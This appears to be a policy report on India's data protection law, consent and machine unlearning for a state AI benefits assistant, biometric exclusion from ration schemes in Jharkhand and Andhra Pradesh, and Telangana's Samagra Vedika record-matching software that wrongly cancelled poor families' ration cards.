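Section 6 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. People must be able to withdraw consent about as easily as they gave it, and the organisation has to prove that they agreed. A box ticked on a pension application would probably not meet these requirements, but the state will rarely need the applicant's consent.

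Section 7 allows a public body to use personal data without fresh consent to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit. Either the person must have already agreed to the state's use of their data for some other benefit, or the data must already be in a government register that the central government has approved for the purpose. A ration department could therefore consult an approved pension database without asking the people listed in it for consent.

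The 2025 Rules, which fill in the details of the Act, set conditions on this power. The department may use only the data it needs, must make reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate, and must give people a contact for questions. These limits are sensible, and imposing them is more honest than requiring people to sign a consent form.

People who are not asked for consent also lose some of their rights. The Act's rights to see and correct data cover information that people volunteered or agreed to share. If a department took a widow's record from another register without asking her, it is doubtful whether she can see or correct it, although the department must still keep the record accurate when using it to make decisions about her. Section 17 also exempts public bodies from the general duty to erase data they no longer need.

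### Exemptions and the right to information

The central government can exempt an entire public body from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order. Section 17 does not require the exemption to be necessary or proportionate, although a court could still apply the constitutional test. A separate exemption covers the investigation of crimes.

The Act also exempts research and statistical work that follows prescribed standards, provided nobody uses the data to make a decision about a specific person. A ministry might claim this exemption by describing the training of a model on citizens' records as research. The claim would be reasonable if the model only summarised trends, but weak if officials then used it to flag individual households. A statute for a state AI service should settle in advance when the exemption covers such training.

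The Act also changed the Right to Information Act 2005, which lets citizens request government records. Officials could previously withhold personal information if it was unrelated to public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without justification. Even then, they had to release it if a larger public interest required it. The new wording exempts all personal information. The government defends the change by pointing to another clause of the 2005 law, which still lets officials disclose records when the public interest outweighs the harm.

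A public list of ration recipients exposes poor families to scrutiny that richer families avoid, but the same list has helped villagers discover that a shopkeeper was drawing grain in a dead man's name. Journalists and transparency campaigners have challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court. States using AI can avoid much of this conflict between privacy and transparency by publishing error rates and the number of people flagged in each district, since neither identifies anyone if the groups are large enough.

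### What is in force in December 2026

The government is bringing the Act into force in stages.

| Start date | Provisions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions, the legal basis for the Data Protection Board, and the change to the right to information law |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to investigate breaches of their registration conditions |
| 13 May 2027 | Consent and notice, the state's power to process data for benefits, the exemptions, individuals' rights, security duties and penalties |

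Officials have been able to use the broader ground for refusing information requests since 2025, but people won't get the rights that were supposed to justify this change until May 2027.

Consent managers would extend the account aggregator idea beyond finance. A consent manager is a registered company through which people can give, review and withdraw permission for many organisations in one place. It owes its duties to the individual. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, contrasts this with the consent pop-ups on European websites, which serve the website's owner. A consent manager must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. People can't use one until May 2027.

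Companies apply to the Data Protection Board, which had nobody to consider their applications when registration opened. The ministry had invited candidates for chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026. *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites an official as saying that no appointment had been finalised by 14 November. On 26 November, Verma was still asking in *DPDP Dilemma* (2026) whether the Board was ready. The government has five months to fill the posts before the main duties begin. Even a full Board will be in an awkward position when it hears complaints against ministries, because the central government appoints its members.

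Consent managers will also be of limited use for welfare. When a department uses data without consent under section 7, the person has given no consent to withdraw. A consent manager could still show people which departments had opened their records, if the state required departments to report it. This would require a modest change to the software and would probably be more useful to a pensioner than a consent screen.

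### Three uses of one phone call

AI makes the phrase "using data" even vaguer. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list seven states that information can pass through, from collection to action, and argue that each raises its own questions about legal basis and retention. A benefits assistant needs at least three separate rules for how it uses data.

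Suppose the widow calls the assistant to ask why her pension has stopped. To answer her, the software opens her record and sends the relevant lines and her question to a language model. Answering her doesn't change the model's parameters, and the state can delete the text when the call ends. She asked for this use, so asking for her consent again would add little. The state still needs legal authority to open the record, and if a private supplier runs the model, the contract should forbid it from keeping the text it receives.

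The state then has to decide what to keep in its logs. If the assistant gives a caller the wrong deadline, a recording may be her only proof. Logs also help staff find errors, so deleting everything immediately would hurt callers. But a recording kept for appeals can easily become a tool for investigating callers, so the statute's limits on use and storage matter most here. From May 2027, the 2025 Rules will also restrict when the state can delete data, by requiring organisations to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year for certain government purposes.

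Deleting recordings from logs is tedious but possible. Each recording needs an identifier that stays attached to it in backups, supplier systems and test sets. Officials who want to turn a real mistake into a test question should rewrite it with invented names and dates, so that they can keep the question after the recording is deleted.

Training a model on the call is different, because the widow gets her answer whether or not the state does it. Her request therefore doesn't imply that she agrees to it. She can also refuse without losing anything, which makes this the best place to ask for real consent. The assistant could ask after it has dealt with her problem, and should treat silence as a no.

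### Why a trained model is hard to correct

Training changes a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, in small steps. Training on the widow's call shifts many of them slightly, and training on the next call shifts them again from there. Her call therefore isn't stored in one place in the finished model where an engineer could delete it. Subtracting the original shift wouldn't work either, because every later step depended on it.

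When a caller withdraws consent after a model has been trained, the only sure remedy is to remove her call from the training data and retrain. If a state trains on recordings from a million people and one in a thousand withdraws over the following year, it will receive about three requests a day, and no state will retrain a model that often.

Engineers can reduce the retraining needed after a withdrawal by planning for deletion. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. When someone withdraws consent, only the model trained on their data has to be retrained. However, each model learns from less data and may be less accurate. A state that fine-tunes an existing open-weight model can more simply keep the original, which was not trained on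 the calls, and repeat only the fine-tuning.

Other methods use a little extra training to try to make a finished model forget particular material. They are cheaper, but it is hard to tell whether they have worked. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their general abilities kept about 21% of the material they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a routine way to run a model on cheaper machines, the figure rose to about 83%. Newer methods may do better, but a state shouldn't promise that material has been erased just because a model doesn't repeat it.

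### What the state can promise instead

A state can make narrower promises and keep them:

- It will wait, say, 90 days before training on any recording, so that people can withdraw while deletion still works.
- It will remove names, phone numbers and account numbers first, and test whether the finished model repeats passages from the calls.
- After a late withdrawal, it will delete the recording and leave it out of every future model.
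- It will retire each model trained on calls by a fixed date.
- It will not publish the parameters of such a model, because it could never recall the copies.

The consent request should be just as frank. It could tell callers that the state can delete their recording but can't remove what a model has already learned from it, and give the date when that model will be retired. Some people will refuse after hearing this.

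The state can often avoid the problem by paying volunteers to record invented questions in the languages it needs. Their consent is much more convincing because no pension depends on it, and the state can seek out speakers of languages that few callers use. Invented questions will miss some of the confusion and background noise of real calls, but a small set of real recordings from callers who consented could help fill that gap.

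### AIKosh and data about people

Data are hardest to withdraw once the state has shared them. AIKosh, the national repository, collects datasets and models from government and other sources for developers to use. It held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). By December 2025 it had recorded about 26,000 downloads, fewer than five for each dataset it then held. Low use limits the risk, but the platform cannot control a copy once someone has downloaded it.

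The government's safeguards for data about people are mostly general. PIB cites the 2023 Act for personal data and an open data licence for non-sensitive public data on data.gov.in, another government site. The briefing does not describe any AIKosh rule on whether contributors may upload data about people, who checks that they have removed identifying details, or how someone could get a record taken down. Most of the Act takes effect only in May 2027, so the platform's own terms have to provide much of the protection until then.

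People in a dataset can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. A health dataset might list a 61-year-old woman with kidney disease in a village of 400 people, and her neighbours would know who she was. A repository should therefore ask each contributor where the data came from, what the people in it were told, and who tried to re-identify them. If the attempt to re-identify people succeeds, the repository could let approved researchers work with the data on its own computers without taking a copy. It should also keep a list of who has downloaded each dataset, so that it can at least contact them if a person in the data asks to be removed.

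### Consent or limits on use

Supporters of consent argue that officials can't know what each person would accept. One caller may be happy to help improve the assistant, while another fears that a relative will recognise her voice. Asking for consent respects both callers' wishes. The state can also learn from refusals. If 40% of Santali speakers refuse and only 5% of Hindi speakers do, for example, something has probably gone wrong in how the state treats or informs Santali speakers.

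Critics reply that relying on consent leaves individuals to do a regulator's job. Matthan (2017), an Indian technology lawyer, argued in *Beyond Consent* that people can no longer judge how organisations will combine and reuse their data, and that organisations should be accountable for harm whether or not anyone agreed. The argument is even stronger for AI, since even developers often can't predict what a model will reveal. Consent also works poorly for shared information. A ration card lists a whole household, so one member's approval exposes the others' details.

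Limits on use have a weakness too, because they protect people only if somebody enforces them. India's Act lets the state process benefit data without consent, which is defensible, but leaves enforcement to a government-appointed Board. Until an independent body can inspect and penalise departments, a right to refuse optional uses is one of the few protections people can exercise themselves.

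## Measuring who is wrongly excluded before a system becomes compulsory

A right to refuse a fingerprint check is useless at a ration shop where the check is the only way to get grain. Before a state makes such a check compulsory, it needs to know how many entitled people will fail it. Most of India introduced fingerprint checks without finding out. In Jharkhand, a poor eastern state, three economists ran a large experiment while the state was introducing the scanners, and they still disagree with other researchers about what it showed.

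### Why lower spending proves little

Officials have usually measured success by the money saved. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) cites a government claim that removing 23 million duplicate beneficiaries had saved $2.1 billion in food subsidies. Without a survey of the people behind those records, nobody could know how many were real beneficiaries removed by mistake.

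Suppose a shop serves 100 households with 20 kilograms of grain each, and the amount the government supplies falls from 2,000 kilograms to 1,800. The shopkeeper may have been drawing grain for ten households that didn't exist, or ten widows may have received none because their fingertips were too worn to scan. The government saves 200 kilograms in either case.

Leakage, the value the government disburses minus the value beneficiaries receive, is a better measure because calculating it requires asking beneficiaries what they got. But it can also miss the widows. If the government stops sending their grain, the amounts disbursed and received fall by the same amount, and leakage doesn't change. Finding them requires a separate count of exclusion errors.

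Prices can sometimes help distinguish a reduction in fraud from wrongful exclusion. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Barnwal of cooking gas subsidies, which the government began paying through Aadhaar-linked transfers before unexpectedly ending that system. Household purchases of subsidised gas fell by 11 to 14% under the system. After it ended, black-market fuel prices fell by 13 to 19%, presumably because people could divert subsidised gas again. This is good evidence of fraud, though Barnwal could not rule out that some honest households had also lost out.

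### The Jharkhand trial

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) is the final version of the Jharkhand study. The state government let the researchers decide by lottery which of 132 sub-districts would get fingerprint scanners first. Shops in 87 sub-districts started using the scanners from 2016, and the other 45, the control areas, waited until about May 2017. The researchers surveyed 3,840 beneficiaries several times and compared their answers with official records of the grain sent to shops. The sample represented 15.1 million people in 17 of the state's 24 districts.

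In the control areas, about 20% of the value of the grain leaked, but at most 3% of beneficiaries were "ghosts", people who existed only on paper. Removing every ghost would have recovered at most about three of the 20 percentage points. Much of the remaining loss came from shopkeepers who gave real customers less than their full ration. A fingerprint scanner can't prevent this, because a customer can scan her finger and still receive 16 kilograms when the record shows 20.

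Requiring fingerprints left average leakage unchanged, but the share of beneficiaries who received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points. If the scanners had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than one time in ten (p < 0.1). Researchers usually want less than one in twenty, so the estimate is only suggestive. If it is right, it amounts to about 360,000 of the 15.1 million people.

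The results are firmer for the roughly 23% of beneficiaries who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the state made the checks compulsory. The value of what they received fell by around 10%. Averaged over all beneficiaries, the loss was about 2%, which a smaller survey could easily have missed. People in the areas with scanners also made more wasted trips to the shop.

The Supreme Court lacked this evidence in 2018, when one of the judges who upheld Aadhaar saw no sign that more people were being excluded than before. The researchers had already done the fieldwork but did not release their results until February 2020.

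### Sending shops less grain

Fingerprint checks alone could hardly have reduced leakage in Jharkhand, because the state kept sending every shop its full quota. If a customer failed the check, the shopkeeper could keep the grain meant for her. In July 2017 the state began *reconciliation*: it used the scanners' sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and subtracted that amount from the next delivery. A shop that needed 100 kilograms a month but recorded sales of 70 would get 70 the next time.

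The state also applied the rule retroactively. In areas that had received scanners early, the average shop had more than 7,700 kilograms of unsold grain on record, about a month's supply, built up over as many as 11 months. Shopkeepers had already sold much of this grain illegally or let it spoil, but the state still deducted it from new deliveries, so many shops had too little for their customers.

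In the first month, the value of rice and wheat the state sent out fell by 31%. About two-thirds of the reduction came from less leakage, and the other third came from families receiving less. Over four months, the split was nearly even. The chance that a household received no rice or wheat rose by ten percentage points. Shopkeepers and customers complained, and the state suspended the policy within four months. It tried again in August 2018, after the study had ended.

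An official looking only at the accounts could have reported the whole 31% as fraud prevented.

The lottery did not cover reconciliation, which started everywhere at once, so the researchers compared the months before and after. Their case is still fairly strong. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar fall. The cuts were also larger where the scanners had arrived earlier and the paper stocks were bigger. Even before reconciliation began, the bribe shopkeepers expected for a shop licence was 72% lower in those areas than elsewhere, which suggests they expected to have less to steal.

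Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Turning their counts of people into percentages is risky because the counts don't all use the same base. For instance, they reported that an extra 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries, received nothing in July 2017. That implies a base of about 12 million, while the full sample represents 15.1 million.

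### What survives the dispute

Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Anmol Somanchi, economists who study the ration system, objected to how the trial's researchers had publicised their findings. They pointed out on the website Ideas for India that the researchers had written in a newspaper article that leakage "did go down", but had not mentioned that the reform responsible had collapsed within four months. Readers could also have assumed that this finding came from the randomised experiment, which found no reduction.

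They saw the brief fall in leakage mainly as a recovery of grain stolen earlier, with customers bearing about half the loss. In an interview with The Wire, Drèze compared it to shooting at a car's tyres and counting the reduced traffic as a bonus.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan and his co-authors replied that they should have made clear which results were experimental. But they defended the finding, arguing that nobody had offered another explanation for such an abrupt fall in July 2017. They also noted that their critics accepted the evidence of exclusion, which came from the same before-and-after comparison.

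In their reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) doubted that the study contained convincing evidence of any *sustained* reduction in leakage. This concerned them more than the lack of a randomised experiment.

Both sides accept that fingerprint checks alone caused harm without reducing leakage. The evidence also supports a temporary fall in leakage after July 2017, which Drèze and colleagues call "fleeting" but don't deny. A lasting fall has not been shown, so it is too strong to say that Aadhaar reduced corruption in Jharkhand, at least for the period studied.

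The study's most hopeful estimate is that if the state had ignored old stocks and started every shop from zero, leakage would have fallen by less but customers would not have suffered significant harm. The estimate comes from comparing areas where the lottery had given shops more or less time to build up stocks on paper. It assumes that the extra months with scanners affected later results only through those stocks. But customers in the early areas also had longer to link their Aadhaar numbers and learn how the machine worked, which might have softened the shock. The estimate is a good reason to test a clean start, but it doesn't establish that one would be safe.

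### Who held the cancelled cards

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it considered fake. In September 2017 it listed the cancellations among its achievements, but the totals it gave that year ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million cards.

The trial's researchers traced a sample of cards. The Wire reports that the state had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 sampled cards between 2016 and 2018, and that only 26 of those were fake. The other 187, or 88%, belonged to real households. Sampling error might move that figure by about five points, which is too little to make the government's description of the cancelled cards as fake accurate.

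Some of the real households whose cards were cancelled may have been too well off to qualify. Drèze and colleagues think these were a small minority, since most rural households in Jharkhand were eligible and the state had cancelled cards mainly because they lacked an Aadhaar link. Unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families. One belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after going hungry. The government attributed her death to malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it had no Aadhaar link.

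Matching records across databases can cause similar mistakes on a larger scale. The cancellations in Jharkhand needed only a blank field and a deadline.

### Andhra Pradesh's smartcards

The same three economists had earlier studied a biometric system that worked much better. Between 2010 and 2012, the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced smartcards for paying pensions and wages from a rural public works scheme. The cards let payment agents check fingerprints without an internet connection. The researchers again used a lottery to decide which areas went first, this time in eight districts with about 20 million rural residents. They carried out nearly 16,000 household surveys.

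With the smartcards, workers' weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same, so spending data alone would not have shown the gain. Leakage fell from about 31% to 18%. Wages arrived sooner, and the time workers saved collecting them was worth 260 million rupees, slightly more than the system's cost of 240 million.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
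| Main aim | Better service for recipients | Lower spending |
| Rollout | Three to five years | Over 90% of shops within six months |
| Was the check compulsory? | No | Yes |
| When a check failed | Staff could take prints on paper, or a trusted official could vouch for the person | One-time passwords by text message, which many could not receive |
| Who gained from lower leakage | Recipients | The government, partly at recipients' expense |

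The manual overrides in Andhra Pradesh probably prevented a lot of exclusion, but the studies can't show exactly how much. The states ran different programmes with different technology and did not assign overrides at random. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the states to political priorities. They found no significant difference in Jharkhand between shops that worked online and those that worked offline, which is evidence against poor internet connections being the main explanation.

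The surveys also mattered politically. Andhra Pradesh nearly abandoned the smartcards because lower-level officials, who could no longer skim wages as easily, kept reporting faults and inconvenience. In Jharkhand, officials dismissed similar complaints from food activists as exaggerated, but the activists were largely right. A government can't reliably judge complaints by who makes them, so it needs its own evidence from households.

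### Failure rates and face recognition

Almost every ration record in India is now linked to Aadhaar, so the group that suffered most in Jharkhand, people with unlinked records, is much smaller today. But a link doesn't help someone whose fingerprint won't scan, and there seems to be no current official figure for how often scans fail in ration shops. The official count of transactions that pass a biometric check leaves out people who go home without grain, because they made no transaction.

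Older surveys give very different estimates of how many people miss their rations because of Aadhaar problems:

| Survey | Share reporting exclusion from rations |
|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh and West Bengal, 2017–18 | 0.8% |
| Rajasthan, 2017–18 | 2.2% |
| National survey, 2019 | 1.5% |
| Jharkhand villages where every sale needed a fingerprint, 2017 | Up to 20% |

The Jharkhand estimate comes from a survey of about 1,000 households in 32 villages by Drèze and co-authors, as described in Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude*. The survey had no randomised comparison group and covered places where people had few alternatives when a scan failed, so it is weak evidence about India as a whole. But even a lower estimate of 1.5% would be about 12 million people at the scale of the ration system.

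In the national survey, another 3.2% of people missed rations for reasons unconnected with Aadhaar. A trial of a new system therefore needs a control group. Without one, officials can blame the new system for exclusions that would have happened anyway, or attribute exclusions it caused to older problems.

States have started adding other biometric checks. Punjabi Jagran reported in June 2026 that one district had installed iris scanners at all 471 of its ration depots for elderly people and labourers whose fingerprints fail. But people who have had a lens implanted since enrolling, as in cataract surgery, must first update their Aadhaar record. Old people are more likely to have both worn fingertips and cataract surgery, so iris scans can fail for the same people as fingerprint checks.

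Face recognition has mostly entered the ration system through *e-KYC*, a check that people on a ration card must pass to stay on it. Migrant workers from Bihar can now complete the check by smartphone without travelling home, according to a September 2026 report in Dainik Jagran, a Hindi newspaper. That could prevent a lot of exclusion, since a worker in Mumbai might otherwise be removed from his ration card.

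Karnataka's food department planned a face recognition app after crowds and server failures disrupted checks at ration shops, Hruthin (2026) reported in *Ration Card e-KYC ಮಾಡಿಸಲು ಮುಗಿಬಿದ್ದ ಜನ*. Hruthin also reported that ten days later the department extended the deadline and warned people that checks made through the central government's existing app were not valid in the state. Someone whose face matched in that app could therefore still have lacked a valid check.

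No state seems to have published how often face checks for rations wrongly reject people. This error rate matters more for e-KYC than for a monthly purchase, because failing e-KYC can remove someone from the ration list altogether.

### From failed scans to unserved people

The best available figures on how many attempts welfare recipients need to pass a fingerprint check come from a 2018 survey of 633 households in Rajasthan. Fewer than a quarter of recipients passed on their first try, but about 96% passed within four tries.

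Telangana can illustrate what such rates would mean for a whole state. It had 10.54 million ration cards covering 34 million people in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). The calculation here covers everyone on a ration card. It assumes that each household sends one person to the shop each month, that the Rajasthan rates apply, and that the whole household gets no rations if that person fails. It also assumes that a manual override, where one exists, works for nine in ten of those who fail.

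| Rule at the shop | Households unserved | People unserved per month |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no override | 7.9 million | 25.5 million |
| One attempt, with override | 790,000 | 2.5 million |
| Up to four attempts, no override | 420,000 | 1.36 million |
| Up to four attempts, with override | 42,000 | 136,000 |

This illustration is not an estimate for Telangana, whose scanners may be much better than Rajasthan's were in 2018. It shows that a failure rate means little unless we also know the rules for handling failures, since the same scanner could leave 25 million people without grain under one set of rules and fewer than 140,000 under another.

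In Rajasthan, only 4% of people failed four times in a row, probably because people wiped their hands or tried another finger between attempts. Multiplying the failure rate for a single attempt would overestimate this figure. If 75% of people fail once, multiplying predicts that 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%, will fail four times in a row.

Multiplying can also make a system look far too safe. Suppose another scanner fails on 10% of attempts. If each failure were due to chance alone, only one household in 10,000 would fail four times, leaving about 3,400 people in Telangana without grain. Now suppose 2% of households always fail because the member being scanned has worn fingerprints, and the rest fail about 8% of the time. The average is still 10%, but about 680,000 people would go without grain. A laboratory that reported only the average could not distinguish these cases.

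The override rate has the same problem. Dainik Jagran reported that in October 2026 a district in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, began accepting one-time passwords from elderly people whose fingerprint and iris scans both fail. This helps those who have a phone with the right number on record. An override that works for 90% of people may work for almost none of the widows who live alone without a phone.

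### A test plan for an AI service

Suppose a state wants families to renew their ration cards each year through an AI assistant. The assistant checks the caller's face, asks questions in her own language and fills in the form. Officials hope to eventually stop accepting paper applications. A caller could fail to renew because the face check rejects her, the assistant misunderstands her dialect, or she gives up halfway through. The system's logs would not include anyone who never called.

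The state could begin with a *shadow test*. For three months, volunteers renew through the assistant, but staff also process a paper form for each volunteer, so nobody loses grain if the assistant fails. Staff record every failure and its cause. The test is cheap and fairly safe, and can expose obvious faults before a larger trial. It can't show what happens when officials or shopkeepers start turning people away, so the state still needs to test the service in normal use.

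To measure who is wrongly excluded, a government could choose 240 sub-districts and pick by lottery the 120 that get the assistant first. The paper route would stay open everywhere, but staff in the first 120 sub-districts would direct people to the assistant, as they would after a full launch. Governments rarely have enough equipment and trainers to launch everywhere at once, so choosing the order by lottery need not cause much delay.

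Interviewers who work for neither the supplier nor the food department then visit 30 households in each sub-district, 7,200 in all. They should draw the names from the beneficiary list as it stood before the trial, because the current list will omit anyone the new system has removed. They should also visit some homes that were never on the list, to find entitled families that both systems missed. They mainly ask whether the household received its grain last month, but also how much it received, how many trips that took and what went wrong. They then compare the answers with official records.

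Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for measuring exclusion. In the 2019 national survey, 67% of people excluded from a service because of Aadhaar problems still said they were satisfied with Aadhaar.

If 5% of households normally receive nothing, a survey of this size would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 7%. This assumes that results for households in the same sub-district are only slightly correlated. The Jharkhand sample was about half as large, which helps explain why its 2.4-point estimate was uncertain.

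An overall result could still hide serious harm to a small group. The state should name the groups most at risk in advance, such as old people living alone, manual labourers, disabled people, migrants and speakers of smaller languages. A group that makes up 5% of households would contribute only about 360 interviews, which is enough to detect a severe problem but not a moderate one. Interviewers should therefore seek out more people from these groups until each has about 1,500 interviews.

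The state should publish its stopping rule before the trial starts, before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing. In the table below, "added exclusion" means the share of entitled households receiving nothing in areas with the assistant, minus the share in areas without it. The range is the 95% confidence interval.

| Result | What the state does |
|---|---|
| The whole range is below 2 points overall, and below 5 points in every group | Extends the assistant to more areas and keeps surveying |
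| The estimate is within the limits, but the range extends past one of them | Interviews more households before extending it |
| The estimate exceeds a limit, overall or in any group | Stops directing people to the assistant, delivers the missed grain and fixes the fault before trying again |

This rule is stricter than asking whether the harm is "statistically significant". A very small survey would rarely find significant harm, so a ministry could pass that test by interviewing fewer people. Under this rule, a smaller survey produces a wider range, which makes the limit harder to meet. With 7,200 households, the range would extend about 1.3 points either side of the estimate, so the assistant would pass the overall limit only if the estimate were below about 0.7 points.

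The limits are political choices. Two percentage points would mean 680,000 people in a state the size of Telangana. A state could choose a lower limit and pay for a larger survey. Passing the test would not justify closing the paper route, since even a good result leaves some people the assistant can't serve. They need a manual fallback and a quick appeal.

A survey every six months is also too slow to catch a sudden failure. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend monitoring recipients' experience in real time, for example by phoning them from call centres. The state could call a fresh sample each month, visit a smaller number of households without phones, and suspend the assistant in any area where missed rations rise sharply. Frequent checks will cause some false alarms, but sending a few families back to paper forms for a month does much less harm than leaving them without food.

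A supplier can replace an AI model overnight, a problem that seldom arises with fingerprint scanners. The state should therefore repeat the shadow test whenever the model, the face-matching threshold or the instructions change, paying closest attention to the groups that had the worst results last time. A full trial for every update would be excessive, but a major new version may need one.

The trial must also cover the rules the state intends to enforce later. Drèze and colleagues note that the Jharkhand researchers originally planned to study only fingerprint checks, yet most of the damage came when the state later used the scanners' records to cut deliveries. An AI assistant might look harmless while renewal is optional and then exclude thousands once officials start cancelling cards at a deadline. If the state adds such a deadline after the trial, it should test the system again, starting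 in a few areas where staff can restore a cancelled card the same day.

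## Using software to decide who is eligible for benefits

A family can lose its rations if a government database wrongly shows that it owns a car, even if its fingerprints scan correctly. Several Indian states now look for disqualifying facts such as car ownership using record matching (also called entity resolution), software that decides whether entries in different databases refer to the same person.

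### How one false match gives a poor family a car

Many databases lack a common identity number, so the software has to match records by comparing names, addresses and dates of birth, which clerks record in different ways. The human rights organisation Amnesty International gives the example of "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna", which an exact comparison would treat as two people.

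Its technical explainer on the software used in Telangana, a southern state, describes the usual method. The software confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, a car owner. The steps below apply the method to these two men, using invented scores.

1. The software cleans the records by putting names, dates and addresses into a common format.
2. It groups records that have something in common, such as a district and part of a name, and compares only records within a group. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing every possible pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
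3. It scores how similar the two men's records are. The names might score 0.80 out of 1 and the addresses 0.90, for an average of 0.85. If the vehicle record has no date of birth, nothing pulls the score down.
4. It compares the score with a threshold that engineers have chosen. If the threshold is 0.80, it treats the two men as one.
5. It merges their records into a single profile, which now contains one man's ration card and the other man's car. Any house or salaried job already linked to Syed Hyder Ali comes too.
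6. It applies the eligibility rule. A household with a four-wheeler can't have a ration card, so the software marks Syed Ali's family as ineligible.

The vehicle record is accurate and the rule is the one the state intended, but the record was matched to the wrong family. An official who sees only the final result will read that this family owns a car.

A threshold of 0.90 would have protected Syed Ali, but it would also miss some real car owners whose names are spelled differently across records. Engineers often estimate the harm from each kind of error and choose the threshold that minimizes the total. A finance department can easily price the grain that goes to a car owner, but no budget includes what a hungry family loses. Amnesty International argues that governments also need to find fraud to justify buying the software, which pushes them to accept more false matches. That concern is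 reasonable, but no public document shows where Telangana set its threshold.

### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Telangana's system, Samagra Vedika, began in 2016 as a tool that the private company Posidex Technologies built for police in the state capital, Hyderabad, to profile people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera. The software searches up to 30 government databases, including records of vehicles, property, pensions, and electricity and water connections.

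Officials still had to check applications in person, and they could overrule the software. They had to give reasons and evidence to overrule it, but not to agree with it.

Syed Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, was 67 when the journalists met her, and peeled garlic for a living. The state had cancelled her ration card in 2016, left her application for a new one undecided for four years, and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. With help from ASEEM, a local charity, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake, but then told her that her family's income was too high. The journalists found that this was also untrue. In January 2024 she still had no card. The false match explains the 2021 rejection, but doesn't by itself explain the 2016 cancellation.

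The software also linked a car to the family of Maher Bee, whose husband can't drive because polio paralysed his left leg. She was buying rice at 10 rupees a kilogram instead of 3, from dealers who had diverted it from the ration system. In November 2023 the state's High Court found her eligible for a card, but only when the government next issued new ones.

### What the court-ordered recheck found

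Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The government initially said everyone affected was a fraudulent claimant.

SQ Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations. The High Court dismissed his case, but on 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), ordered Telangana to carry out field checks on every card it had cancelled under central government directives from 2016. The court also ordered the state's most senior civil servant to explain what field checks, if any, the state had done before the cancellations. Chowdhury (2022) reported in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* that the judges told the state at the hearing that it could not cancel cards before verifying them.

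By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a recheck. Officials had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

Those 15,471 cards are only 0.8% of the roughly 1.9 million in the case, but the number of wrongful cancellations was probably much higher, because another 286,000 applications were still waiting and most former cardholders hadn't applied. Some had presumably died, moved away or become better off, while others may not have known about the recheck. People with good claims were more likely to apply, so the 7.5% rate shouldn't be applied to all 1.9 million cards.

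The sources do not provide enough information to estimate what share of the cancellations the software caused. The count of cancellations starts two years before the state began using Samagra Vedika. The News Minute's *Telangana govt to issue new ration cards to all eligible families* cites a minister as saying that the state revoked 246,000 cards because people had returned to neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, a reason unrelated to software. The state used 17 criteria for cancelling cards, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards*. Masood's lawyer blamed wrongly entered Aadhaar numbers as well as the algorithm.

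Even the total number of cancellations is in doubt. Deccan Chronicle's *SM messages spark e-KYC panic by linking Telangana ration cards to Bengal* cites records of only 411,306 since Telangana became a state in 2014. The direct evidence against the software comes from individual families. The journalists visited three of the about ten families in Masood's petition and confirmed that Samagra Vedika had wrongly tagged all three.

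### The state's defence

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in Telangana's IT department, told the journalists that the old system of in-person checks was opaque, depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. His criticism is fair, since an official who visits homes can demand a bribe or favour a relative. Ranjan also said that departments had tested the software on samples in several places and found "very high levels of accuracy".

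The state has given several figures for that accuracy. In 2019, Ranjan claimed to be able to produce a person's entire digital footprint from a name with about 96% accuracy, according to HuffPost India (2020). In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said the software filtered out spurious applications with up to 95% efficiency, compared with 84% before. The government has also said it linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and had corrected most of the errors.

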